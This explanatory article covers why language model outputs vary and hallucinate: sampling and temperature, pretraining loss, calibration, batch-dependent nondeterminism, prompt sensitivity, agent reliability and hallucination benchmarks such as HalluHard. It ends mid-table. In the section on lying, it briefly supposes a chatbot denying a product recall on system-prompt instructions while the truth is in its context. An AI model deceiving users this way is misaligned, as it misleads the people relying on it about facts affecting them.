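# Hallucination and imitation as sources of unpredictability in language model outputs

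## How a language model produces text and how it is tuned

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on large language models. Their replies are hard to predict because the same question can produce different answers on different occasions, and some of those answers are fluent but made up. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. On 11 May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open-source model, three times for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. The prompt requested a day and month, and only "if you know". The model answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, all of which were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

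DeepSeek-V3 is now an old model, but newer ones failed in much the same way. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek "What does PGGB stand for?" in November 2025. One reply named a term from statistics, another an investment fund, and a third a group purchase. All were wrong, and none of the models declined to answer.

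In the birthday trial, DeepSeek-V3 produced a new date each time, although the prompt left room to decline. The dates changed from run to run because of the way a model generates text, and its training has more to do with why it gave a date at all.

### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

A model works on tokens, which are chunks of text such as a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Text is not split by a rule that a reader would guess. For example, DeepSeek's name, in capitals, splits into D, EEP, SEE and K. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds the name contains, it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The correct answer is one, but the model receives EEP as a single token rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, spelled the name letter by letter and counted correctly.

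Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of them. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how a model generates text one token at a time. The model uses the text so far, called the context, to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A separate procedure, the decoder, picks a token and appends it to the context, and the process repeats with the longer text.

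A language model chooses each token from a finite list, but the number of possible passages grows exponentially with length. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different twenty-token continuations. Each choice also depends on the tokens before it. Once "15" is in the context as the start of a birthday, the model continues a date that begins with 15.

The simplest decoder always takes the most probable token, which is greedy decoding. Most chatbots instead sample: the decoder draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that a token with a probability of 20% comes up in about one draw out of five. A setting called temperature, written *T*, adjusts the odds before the draw. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, its probability is

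$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely token, and a high one spreads it towards less likely tokens. The table below applies the formula to a birthday question, using invented probabilities and assuming that only four tokens could begin the reply.

| First token of the reply (invented figures) | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
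| "03" | 53% | 40% | 33% |
| "15" | 30% | 30% | 28% |
| "01" | 13% | 20% | 23% |
| "I", opening "I don't know" | 3% | 10% | 16% |

At a temperature of 1, two runs of this imaginary model would start with the same token only 30% of the time, so three different birthdays in three attempts would not be surprising. At a temperature of 0.5, the runs would agree 39% of the time, and under greedy decoding every run would begin with "03".

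A low temperature would not correct the imaginary model's errors. Greedy decoding would make its answer repeatable but just as wrong. It would also remove the one honest reply on the list, since "I don't know" was never the most probable opening. Sampling explains why the date changes, but not why nine-tenths of the probability is on dates.

### What pretraining rewards

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside it. DeepSeek-V3 has about 600 billion of them. Developers first set the parameters through pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of documents. An optimisation procedure compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

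The quantity that pretraining reduces is the loss, which Kalai and colleagues write as

$$L(\hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log \hat{p}(x)\right]$$

Here *p* is the distribution of the training text, *x* is a text drawn from it, and *p̂*(*x*) is the probability that the model assigns to that text, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. 𝔼 is an average. Each token in the texts that people wrote adds a penalty to the loss, and the penalty grows as the model's probability for that token shrinks. With natural logarithms, a token with a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 1% adds 4.6.

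Nothing in the formula refers to truth. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, the statements in the training text carry no "true/false" labels, and the model learns only from positive examples of fluent language. A small invented case makes the effect visible. Suppose the training text gives a man's birth month four times, three times as June and once, correctly, as October. A model that assigns probability *q* to June and the rest to October has an average loss of

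$$-\left(0.75 \log q + 0.25 \log (1-q)\right)$$

which is lowest at *q* = 0.75, where it comes to 0.56. A model with the odds reversed, three to one in favour of the true month, has a loss of 1.11. It is the more truthful of the two and by the measure of pretraining it is the worse, by a factor of about two. The best possible score goes to the model that reproduces the mixture in the text, errors included.

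Much text is accurate, and predicting it well takes something that functions as knowledge. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that contains "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. To continue it reliably, a model needs a method for multiplying. Pretraining therefore pushes models towards truth, but only indirectly, by training them to predict what people tend to write.

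The push fails where the text has no pattern to offer. Questions about birthdays are, in most documents, followed by dates. A model can learn the form of the answer from millions of examples while the particular date appears once or never, and the form alone is enough to put high probability on some date or other. (Kalai and colleagues derive from this a lower bound on the errors of base models, which holds even if every sentence in the training text is true.)

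### From base model to assistant

A base model continues documents, and a question in a document is not always followed by its answer. If the question appears in a list of exam questions, for example, a sensible continuation is the next question. To get replies from a base model, developers format the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, put the request in the user's turn, and end the text where the assistant is about to speak, so that the most probable continuation is a reply.

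Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, studied this kind of prompting as a baseline. According to Marks and colleagues, their prompt opened with fourteen sample conversations in which the assistant behaved helpfully. Such a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters. The model works as it did before, and its responses are helpful because the request follows examples of helpful behavior. Marks and colleagues treat the assistant in these dialogues as a character whose lines the model writes, and hold that this stays true after further training.

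Today's products do not rely on prompting alone. After pretraining comes tuning, also called post-training, which covers all the later training meant to shape behaviour. It takes two main forms, and *Select and Improve* (2026) puts them side by side. In fine-tuning, developers collect prompts *x* with example answers *y* and adjust the model, written π, to increase

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

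This is the pretraining loss over again with the sign reversed, applied to answers that the developers chose. In training by reward, the developers supply prompts and a scoring rule *R*, and the model generates the answers. The training then increases the average score:

$$\sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right]$$

Fine-tuning moves the model towards a supplied example answer, whether or not anything in the model's parameters supports it. If the example gives an obscure person's birthday, training makes that string more probable and may also make the model more likely to state birthdays confidently in general. Training by reward instead scores answers the model itself produces and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. This can favour true answers, but only to the extent that the scoring rule checks for truth, for example by checking the answer to a mathematics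 problem or running a piece of code. A rule built on people's preferences favours the answers people prefer, which may not be true.

In practice, developers combine these methods. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes three stages that produce the base model: pretraining, a "midtraining" stage and an extension to longer contexts. Fine-tuning follows, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning, the general name for training by reward. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the accepted answer more probable relative to the rejected one. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes the rewards in the reinforcement learning stage as verifiable, meaning that a program can determine whether an answer passes. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) followed the same recipe without reinforcement learning, using 2.1 million example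 answers for fine-tuning and 150,000 pairs for preference tuning.

A system prompt is another means of control, and it involves no training. It is a block of instructions that the company running a chatbot places in the context, usually before the user's first message and out of the user's sight. It can set a tone, rule out subjects or include an instruction to admit uncertainty. The model processes these instructions like any other tokens in the context, though tuning can make it much more likely to follow them. Similarly, the words "if you know" in the birthday prompt could make the model more likely to decline, but nothing in the sampling loop looks up the date and stops if it is missing.

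### Calibration

The usual standard for judging the probabilities behind a model's replies is calibration, which comes from weather forecasting. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, on 20% of the days given a 20% chance, and so on. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the answers to which it assigns a probability of 70% are correct 70% of the time.

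Calibration is a weaker property than accuracy. If it rains on three days out of ten, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are of little use because they are the same for wet and dry days.

Base models tend to be well calibrated, at least on questions where researchers can easily check this, and the loss explains why. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) consider a model that puts 70% on its top answer across a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering the top answer's probability somewhat in all those cases would reduce the loss, so if that adjustment is easy to learn, the model should already have learned it in pretraining. To test calibration beyond multiple choice, they sampled many replies to each question, grouped those with the same meaning ("Paris", "It's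 Paris") and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated, but tuned models and base models that reasoned step by step before answering were not.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured how much tuning worsened calibration in six open models, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They sorted the models' probabilities into ten bands and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. The gap averaged about 6 percentage points for the base models and about 22 for the tuned versions in their normal dialogue format, even though the tuned versions answered more questions correctly. The increase varied widely, from 6 to 11 points in one large Llama model and from 6 to 42 in a small Gemma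 model. Most of the increase remained when the tuned models were run without the dialogue format, so tuning itself caused most of it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the problem to neglect, because developers optimise what they measure and generally do not measure calibration.

Even perfect calibration would not have prevented the wrong birthday answers. A base model with no information about a man's birthday could assign a probability of 1/365 to each date and be perfectly calibrated, but a date sampled from those probabilities would be wrong 364 times out of 365. The reply gives the date but not its probability, so a reader cannot tell it from a date that the model had learned from a thousand documents.

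Hallucination here means a model's tendency to fill a gap by presenting as fact a plausible statement that is false or unsupported by its sources. Imitation is its tendency to produce what the training text or the text so far makes likely, whether or not that is true or wanted.

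## What makes an output unpredictable

An output is unpredictable if someone who knows the model and the prompt still can't tell what it will be. This can happen in three ways, and each needs its own test.

Run-to-run variation occurs when the same model gives different outputs for the same input. The test is to send one prompt many times and compare the replies. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for the same person in response to the same prompt.

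A model shows context sensitivity when its output changes a lot in response to differences in wording or earlier text that should not matter, such as a typo or different labels on multiple-choice options. To test for this, a researcher writes several versions of a prompt that share one right answer, sends each version several times, and checks whether the replies differ more between versions than within them. Without the repeats, the researcher could mistake run-to-run variation for an effect of the wording.

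Unforeseen generalisation is behaviour after training that the developers did not expect from the training data. In some experiments, training on a narrow task changed behaviour far outside that task. To test for it, the developers write down before training how they expect the model to behave on inputs unlike the training examples, then check afterwards. Suppose they fine-tune a model on a thousand correct birthdays and expect it to learn only those. If it then starts giving dates for obscure people about whom it used to answer "I don't know", it has generalised in a way they did not foresee. The model may give the same date on every run and under every phrasing, so the other two tests would miss this change.

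### Randomness and error

Unpredictability differs from randomness, because random outcomes can be predictable in aggregate even when each one is not. Nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, but a thousand tosses will almost always give between 450 and 550 heads. Similarly, a company that runs a chatbot may be able to predict what share of a million replies will be refusals, even though a user cannot predict the reply to a single question.

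Unpredictability is also different from error, because a model can be reliably wrong. Statisticians use the bias-variance decomposition to separate consistent from inconsistent error, and *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applied it to language models. Suppose a researcher asks two models for the capital of France ten times each. Model A answers "Lyon" every time, while Model B answers "Paris" six times and names four different wrong cities once each.

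To score the answers, write each one as a list with a place for every city, putting 1 for the city named and 0 for the rest. The error of an answer is its squared distance from the correct list. That is 0 for "Paris" and 2 for any other city, since a wrong answer has a 1 where there should be a 0 and a 0 where there should be a 1. If *y* is the correct list, *f* the model's answer on one run and *f̄* the average of its answers, then

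$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert y-f\rVert^2\right]}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\lVert y-\bar f\rVert^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \bar f-f\rVert^2\right]}_{\text{variance}}$$

Model A's average answer is "Lyon", so all its error is bias. Model B's average answer puts 0.6 on Paris and 0.1 on each of the four wrong cities. Its squared bias is 0.4² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.2, and the remaining 0.6 of its error is variance. The table adds a model C, which answers "Paris" nine times and "Lyon" once.

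| Model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance as share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Lyon" ten times | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| B: "Paris" six times, four other cities once each | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 75% |
| C: "Paris" nine times, "Lyon" once | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

Model A is the easiest to predict and the least accurate. A user could get the right answer from model B by asking ten times and taking the most common reply, but this would not work for model A.

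Hägele and colleagues call the last column error-incoherence. It measures variance as a share of total error, so model C can have a higher value than model B even though it makes fewer mistakes and its answers vary less. Random guessing also falls short of 100%. A model that picked a birthday at random from 365 dates would have an error of about 1.99, half from bias and half from variance, because its average answer is also far from the truth.

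### Variation with the sampling switched off

Greedy decoding, which chatbot services offer as a temperature of zero, removes the random draw. Repeated runs of the same prompt should then give identical outputs, but on most services they still differ. Horace He and colleagues traced the differences to arithmetic in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the American AI company Thinking Machines.

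Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In an extreme case, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the computer rounds the first sum, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model performs a huge number of additions for each token, and doing them in a different order can shift the final scores very slightly.

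A popular explanation for the changing order was that a graphics chip does many calculations in parallel and adds up the results as they finish. Horace He and colleagues reject this explanation because the kind of addition that would cause the problem is rarely used when a model computes its scores. They attribute the changing order to the number of requests that a server handles at once. As LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains, a server groups several users' requests into a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums. When a user sends the same prompt twice, the sums can therefore be split differently because other people's traffic has changed. Servers without graphics chips have the same problem, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), who also describes the fix.

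The shift in the scores is usually too small to change the output. It matters only when the top two tokens have almost equal scores, because different runs can then pick different tokens and continue from different texts. When He and colleagues repeated a single prompt at temperature zero, they got 80 different completions. According to msuiche's blog post about the work, *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, all of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. The researchers then rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition. This made every completion identical but slowed the model down. LMSYS has since built on the fix in SGLang, its software for running models.

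### Agents that succeed on some runs

In a long task, small differences between runs can decide whether the task succeeds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured this in agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a database. The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and ran every task five times. One set of tasks, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web searches and work with files. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service, and the researchers used only the 26 airline tasks that had passed an earlier check for marking errors.

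Their measure of outcome consistency is

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(2\hat p_t - 1\right)^2$$

where *T* is the number of tasks and *p̂*ₜ is the share of runs on which the agent succeeded at task *t*. An agent that always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and always fails on the others scores 1. An agent that succeeds on three runs out of five at every task has the same accuracy and scores 0.04. The first is much easier to work with, because its users can learn which jobs to keep away from it.

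Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and newer ones did not reliably do better. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to do a task. Agents also tended to use the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. In *New Paper*, a summary of an earlier draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put the consistency scores between 30% and 75%. The published version acknowledges that the draft miscalculated this measure, so the range may be off.

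Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, so that only sources of variation such as rounding would remain. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, have no such setting, so their runs still include random sampling. Agents tested on GAIA also browse the open web, where pages can change between runs. The scores therefore measure whole systems under realistic conditions, without isolating the variation that comes from the model.

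Variation would do less harm if an agent could warn its user when it was likely to have failed. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, and used the answers to measure calibration and discrimination. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. An agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks and reports 70% every time has perfect calibration and no discrimination. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, Anthropic's Claude models in particular. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones, so their users can know roughly how often an agent fails but not which tasks it failed.

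### Changes in wording and format

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence of context sensitivity in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They changed only the layout of prompts: capitalization, spacing, and the punctuation after labels such as "Answer". For each of 53 tasks, they sampled ten layouts that a person might plausibly choose and measured the difference in accuracy between the best and the worst. The median difference was 7.5 percentage points. For one task with LLaMA-2-13B, the difference was 76 points. The accuracy of GPT-3.5, the strongest model in the study, varied by up to 56 points when they searched 320 layouts. A layout that suited one model often did not suit another.

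Those models are long out of date, and newer ones have improved but are still affected. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt shifted accuracy by up to 30 points. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and smaller open models on standard benchmarks in *Brittlebench* (2026). They altered the questions in ways meant to leave the right answer unchanged, and in sample checks 99.8% of the altered questions still held all the crucial information. The table gives the accuracy lost under the most harmful change of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

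| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, split or merged words, extra spaces | 6.5 points | 9.3 points | 9.4 points |
| Stray characters before or after the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added material, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

The two commercial models handled stray characters far better than the small Llama model did, but typing errors hurt all three. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and might do better with more. Even a single type of change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases.

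Average accuracy can hide much of this variation, because some answers change from right to wrong while others change from wrong to right. Romanou and colleagues therefore split the variance of the marks into a part due to the question and a part due to its wording. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in all four of its wordings and another in only two of its four. With 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the marks have a variance of 0.1875. Of this, 0.0625 arises because one question is harder than the other, and the remaining 0.125, two-thirds of the total, arises because the answer to the second question changes with its wording. In the real data, wording accounted for up to half of the variance for some models. But the researchers ran each wording only once, so their figure includes any run-to-run variation, and they treat it as an upper limit.

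*When Stability Fails* (2026) reports an experiment with repeated runs in which models received a table of gene activity and had to list the 20 most important genes. Two prompts asked for this in similar words. Repeating either prompt could produce very stable lists, yet for some models the lists from the two prompts shared hardly any genes. Testing only one prompt would have made those models look consistent. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so part of the difference may have been a reasonable response to the instructions.

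Some prompt changes have little effect. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested eight models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, with no added instructions, with an instruction to act as an expert, and with a fixed format. The frontier models stayed between 97% and 99% accuracy throughout, and an equivalence test confirmed that the differences were negligible. The conflict with *Brittlebench* is smaller than it may seem, because the LSAT study changed the instructions around the questions and put no errors into the questions themselves. Its strongest models were also reasoning models that answered almost every question correctly, and a small change to the prompt is unlikely to change an answer that has nearly all the probability.

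The wording of instructions matters more when tasks are harder and more open-ended. When Rabanser and colleagues paraphrased the instructions to their agents, most frontier models performed almost as well on τ-bench, where only a few actions are possible at each step, but several did much worse on GAIA. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the question can lead to a different web search, and every later step depends on what that search finds. The same agents usually recovered from broken tools and failed connections.

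### Longer reasoning and inconsistent errors

Hägele and colleagues tested whether the inconsistent part of a model's error grows as the model reasons for longer. They collected at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The question sets included GPQA, which covers hard science, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. The models also tried to fix bugs in real software, and the researchers scored each attempt by the tests the repaired code passed.

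Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where models reasoned for longer. Models also reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain this result. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The answers with longer reasoning were substantially less consistent but about as accurate. The software tasks showed the same pattern when the researchers counted actions instead of measuring reasoning length.

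Reasoning itself does not seem to make models erratic. When the researchers raised the reasoning budget, the setting that controls how much a model may reason, accuracy rose and the share of variance fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Inconsistency was associated with unusually long attempts at a given question. This may be because a model that has taken a wrong turn writes more while trying to recover, or because a long text has more places to go wrong, since each mistake stays in the context. The experiments did not test either explanation.

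Larger models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy and Llama 3 was an exception. As with models C and B, variance can make up a larger share of the error even as the amount of variance falls.

The measure also combines context sensitivity with run-to-run variation. For GPQA and MMLU, the 30 answers came from three runs with each of ten sets of worked examples placed before the question, so some of the variance comes from the change in examples. The published share does not separate the two effects.

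When several o4-mini answers to GPQA questions were averaged, variance, the inconsistent part of the error, fell in proportion to the number of answers, as expected, but bias did not change. Agents often can't use this method because some actions, such as payments, can't be undone and tried again.

### Which variation comes from hallucination and imitation

An output can change for reasons unrelated to what the model learned, such as rounding on the hardware or a web page that changes between two runs of an agent. This can happen even when every version of the output is true. Two completions may give the same facts in different words, or two agents may finish the same job by different routes.

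But rounding can only decide between tokens that are almost equally probable. If a model puts 99% of its probability on "Paris", no rounding error will change its answer to "Lyon". If it has no information about a birthday and spreads its probability over dozens of dates, a random draw, a rounding error or a misplaced comma can change the answer. Hallucination explains this part of the variation, because many dates would be equally plausible. But hallucinated answers don't always vary, since model A gives the false answer "Lyon" every time.

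Imitation may explain much of the context sensitivity. Pretraining rewards a model for using every clue about what comes next, and spelling and layout are clues to the kind of document it is continuing. A typing error can therefore change the likely next words even when it doesn't change the right answer. None of the experiments on wording tested this explanation directly. Another possible explanation is that a typing error or an extra space can change how the text splits into tokens, so that the model receives a familiar word in unfamiliar pieces, much as it received the letters of DEEPSEEK.

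A researcher can remove some of these causes by running an open model with greedy decoding and routines whose results don't depend on batch size. The model would then give the same birthday on every run, but rewording the question could still change the answer.

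## What counts as a hallucination, and how often models hallucinate

A model that gives the same wrong birthday on every run is still hallucinating, so counting how often its answers change does not measure how often it hallucinates. Researchers need a definition they can apply to a single statement, but they have not agreed on one.

Hallucinations are often divided by what they conflict with. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the prompt, including any documents in it. If a user pastes in a report that gives a company's founding year as 1987 and the model's summary gives 1978, the error is intrinsic. An extrinsic hallucination contradicts the training data or, in looser use, real-world facts. DeepSeek-V3's birthday answers were extrinsic because the prompt didn't give the date.

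Some authors define hallucination differently. HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* divides hallucinations into "factual" and "faithful" ones, and the faithful kind includes omitted requirements and formatting errors. Under this definition, a reply in three paragraphs could be a hallucination if the user asked for two. A rate that includes such errors is not comparable with one that covers only false statements.

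Training data is an awkward standard because outsiders usually can't search it. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out in *HalluHard* that some tests use Wikipedia as a stand-in, but a model may have learned a fact from another source that disagrees with Wikipedia. They call an output a hallucination if neither the knowledge stored in the model's parameters nor the documents in its context support it. Since nobody can look up a fact in a model's parameters, they tell the model to cite a source for each claim, and then they check the source.

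The definition given earlier is broad, because a statement presented as fact counts as a hallucination if it is either false or unsupported. The two often go together, but not always. The table applies each test to some awkward cases.

| Case | False? | Unsupported? | Hallucination on the broad definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guessed birthday that happens to be right | No | Yes | Yes |
| A real paper cited for something it does not say | Often | Yes | Yes |
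| "DEEPSEEK contains two Ds" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A common error repeated from the training text | Yes | No | Yes |
| An invented birthday in a story the user asked for | Not a factual claim | Yes | No |

Lucky guesses are the hardest of these to detect. If DeepSeek-V3 had happened to give Kalai's real birthday, it would have had no better basis for that date than for the wrong ones, but a grader would have counted the answer as knowledge. This hardly matters with birthdays, because random guesses are almost never right. On a four-option multiple-choice test, though, a model that guesses at 100 questions will get about 25 right, and none of those will be counted as hallucinations.

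Fan and colleagues give an example of a model citing a real paper for a claim the paper contradicts. The model described SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, as covering time-sensitive knowledge and cited the correct paper. According to that paper, however, SimpleQA questions must have answers that do not change over time. A reader who checked only that the paper existed would have missed the error.

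Whether the miscounted letter is a hallucination depends on the definition. DeepSeek-V3's answer was false, and it contradicted the prompt, which contained the word. Fan and colleagues would still exclude it, because they treat reasoning errors such as 1 + 1 = 3 as a separate failure. They also exclude errors that come from stale or skewed training data, which would rule out many imitative falsehoods (false statements that models repeat because people often write them). One practical reason to separate these errors is that they need different remedies. Spelling out the word fixed the letter count, but careful reasoning won't produce a birthday that the model never learned. A user who only wants to know how often to believe an answer has less reason to separate them.

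The definition needs the words "presented as fact" to exclude fiction. A model writing a detective story can invent a birthday for the detective without misleading anyone, but an invented birthday in a biography of a real person would be a hallucination. A grader therefore has to know what the user asked for as well as what the model wrote.

### Lying and bullshit

Lying is usually defined as saying something you believe is false because you want someone else to believe it. DeepSeek-V3's false dates don't fit this definition, because there is no sign that the model had the right date and withheld it. A chatbot comes closer to lying if it denies a product recall on instructions from its system prompt, since the true information is in its context. Readers can't distinguish the two cases by the wording of a reply, because a false date looks the same whether or not the model had the correct one.

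Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, reject both "lying" and "hallucinating" as descriptions of what ChatGPT does. They prefer "bullshit", in the sense the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the word in his essay *On Bullshit*. A post on the linguistics blog Language Log, also titled *ChatGPT is bullshit*, quotes Frankfurt's distinction between bullshit and lies. A bullshitter hides what he is up to but, unlike a liar, need not misrepresent the facts or his beliefs about them, and what he says may even be true.

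Hicks and colleagues argue that a language model cannot care about truth and that its developers designed it to produce text that reads like statements of fact. Its true and false sentences therefore come from the same process, which does not distinguish between them. On this view, calling only the false sentences hallucinations is misleading because it implies that something went wrong only in those cases. Hicks and colleagues think the word matters because metaphors shape how policymakers and the public understand a technology, and they claim that "bullshit" is a better guide to how the systems will behave.

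"ChatGPT is bullshit" distinguishes two ways in which a model could be a bullshitter and argues that models clearly meet at least one. The claim that models are indifferent to truth is much easier to defend than the claim that they also try to deceive people about their purposes, as Frankfurt's bullshitter does. A model can do that only if it has intentions.

The pretraining loss takes no account of truth, which supports the charge of indifference in the sense that a model has no motive to be truthful. But the evidence is against the claim that the truth makes no difference to what the model outputs. Base models tend to put higher probabilities on answers that are more often correct, and developers reward tuned models for answers that pass a check. A thermometer has no concern for the temperature either, but its reading still depends on the temperature. Hicks and colleagues could rightly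 reply that this kind of dependence is not concern, but the dependence is what matters for predicting errors. "Bullshit" in their sense applies to every output, so it doesn't give users the distinction they need between a correct date and an invented one.

### How the denominator changes the rate

Researchers who agree on which statements are hallucinations can still report very different rates, because they divide by different totals. Suppose model X is asked 100 questions, answers 50 correctly and 20 wrongly, and replies "I don't know" to the other 30. Model Y answers 80 correctly and 15 wrongly, and declines the other 5.

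| Wrong answers as a share of | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 20% | 15% |
| Questions attempted | 29% | 16% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 40% | 75% |

Model Y does better than the other model on the first two measures but much worse on the third. The third measure covers only the questions a model doesn't know the answer to, and shows how often it guesses. Model Y didn't know the answer to 20 questions and guessed at 15 of them. The first measure may matter more to someone who will ask everyday questions, but the third is the one to check for questions about obscure subjects. A useless model can also have a low rate. A model that declines every question scores 0% on the first and third measures, and the second is undefined because it attempted nothing.

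The hallucination rate also depends on whether one counts claims or answers. If each answer contains five claims, and each claim has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, then 10% of claims are hallucinations but 41% of answers contain at least one.

### Long answers with citations

HalluHard, a test by Fan and colleagues, measures hallucination in long answers and over several turns of conversation. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The questions on research papers come from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half of them with 5 to 30 citations and half with more than 1,000. After each of the tested model's first two answers, a second language model writes a follow-up question, so each conversation has three turns. Except in programming, every question includes an instruction to cite a source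 for each factual claim.

A grading system built on GPT-5-mini then extracts individual claims from the answers and searches the web for the cited sources, opening the full text where it can. It checks whether the reference exists as cited and whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination, even if the citation only has the wrong year or the source partly supports the claim. Admitting uncertainty does not count as a hallucination. The rate is therefore closest to the second measure above, with claims in place of questions.

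To limit costs, the researchers used 100 of the 250 opening questions in each of the three domains with citations and sampled up to five claims per answer. In programming, they used all 200 questions and graded whole responses, failing any that contained an invented package, function or argument. The table gives failure rates for some of the models, rounded to whole percentages.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
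|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 77 | 97 | 95 | 71 | 85 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 34 | 75 | 74 | 32 | 54 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 36 | 53 | 49 | 16 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45 | 84 | 86 | 26 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33 | 30 | 29 | 29 | 30 |

All these models date from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones. The rates also come from deliberately hard tests, which cover obscure subjects and require exact citations. Readers can learn very little about a model from its hallucination rate unless they know which test produced it. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 family models got down to about 1% without web search on LongFact, an older test of long answers about well-documented topics. By contrast, GPT-5 with reasoning failed on 65% of HalluHard.

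In HalluHard, larger and newer models did better. Reasoning helped some of them. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 failed on 46% of claims with no reasoning and 26% at the highest reasoning setting. But adding more reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5.2 did worse at the medium setting than at the low one, and Opus 4.5's failure rate stayed at 45% to 46% at every setting. Temperature made almost no difference. Opus 4.5's failure rate averaged 60.0% at a temperature of 0 and 59.6% at 1.

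Web search lowered the average hallucination rates by a lot, but it did not help everywhere. With search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal questions and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming. Search mainly fixed the references. For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report reference failures and content failures separately. Subtracting the reference failures from the overall rate leaves the rate of claims that cite a real source for something it does not support.

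| Research questions, share of claims | Reference missing or wrong | Real reference, unsupported claim | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
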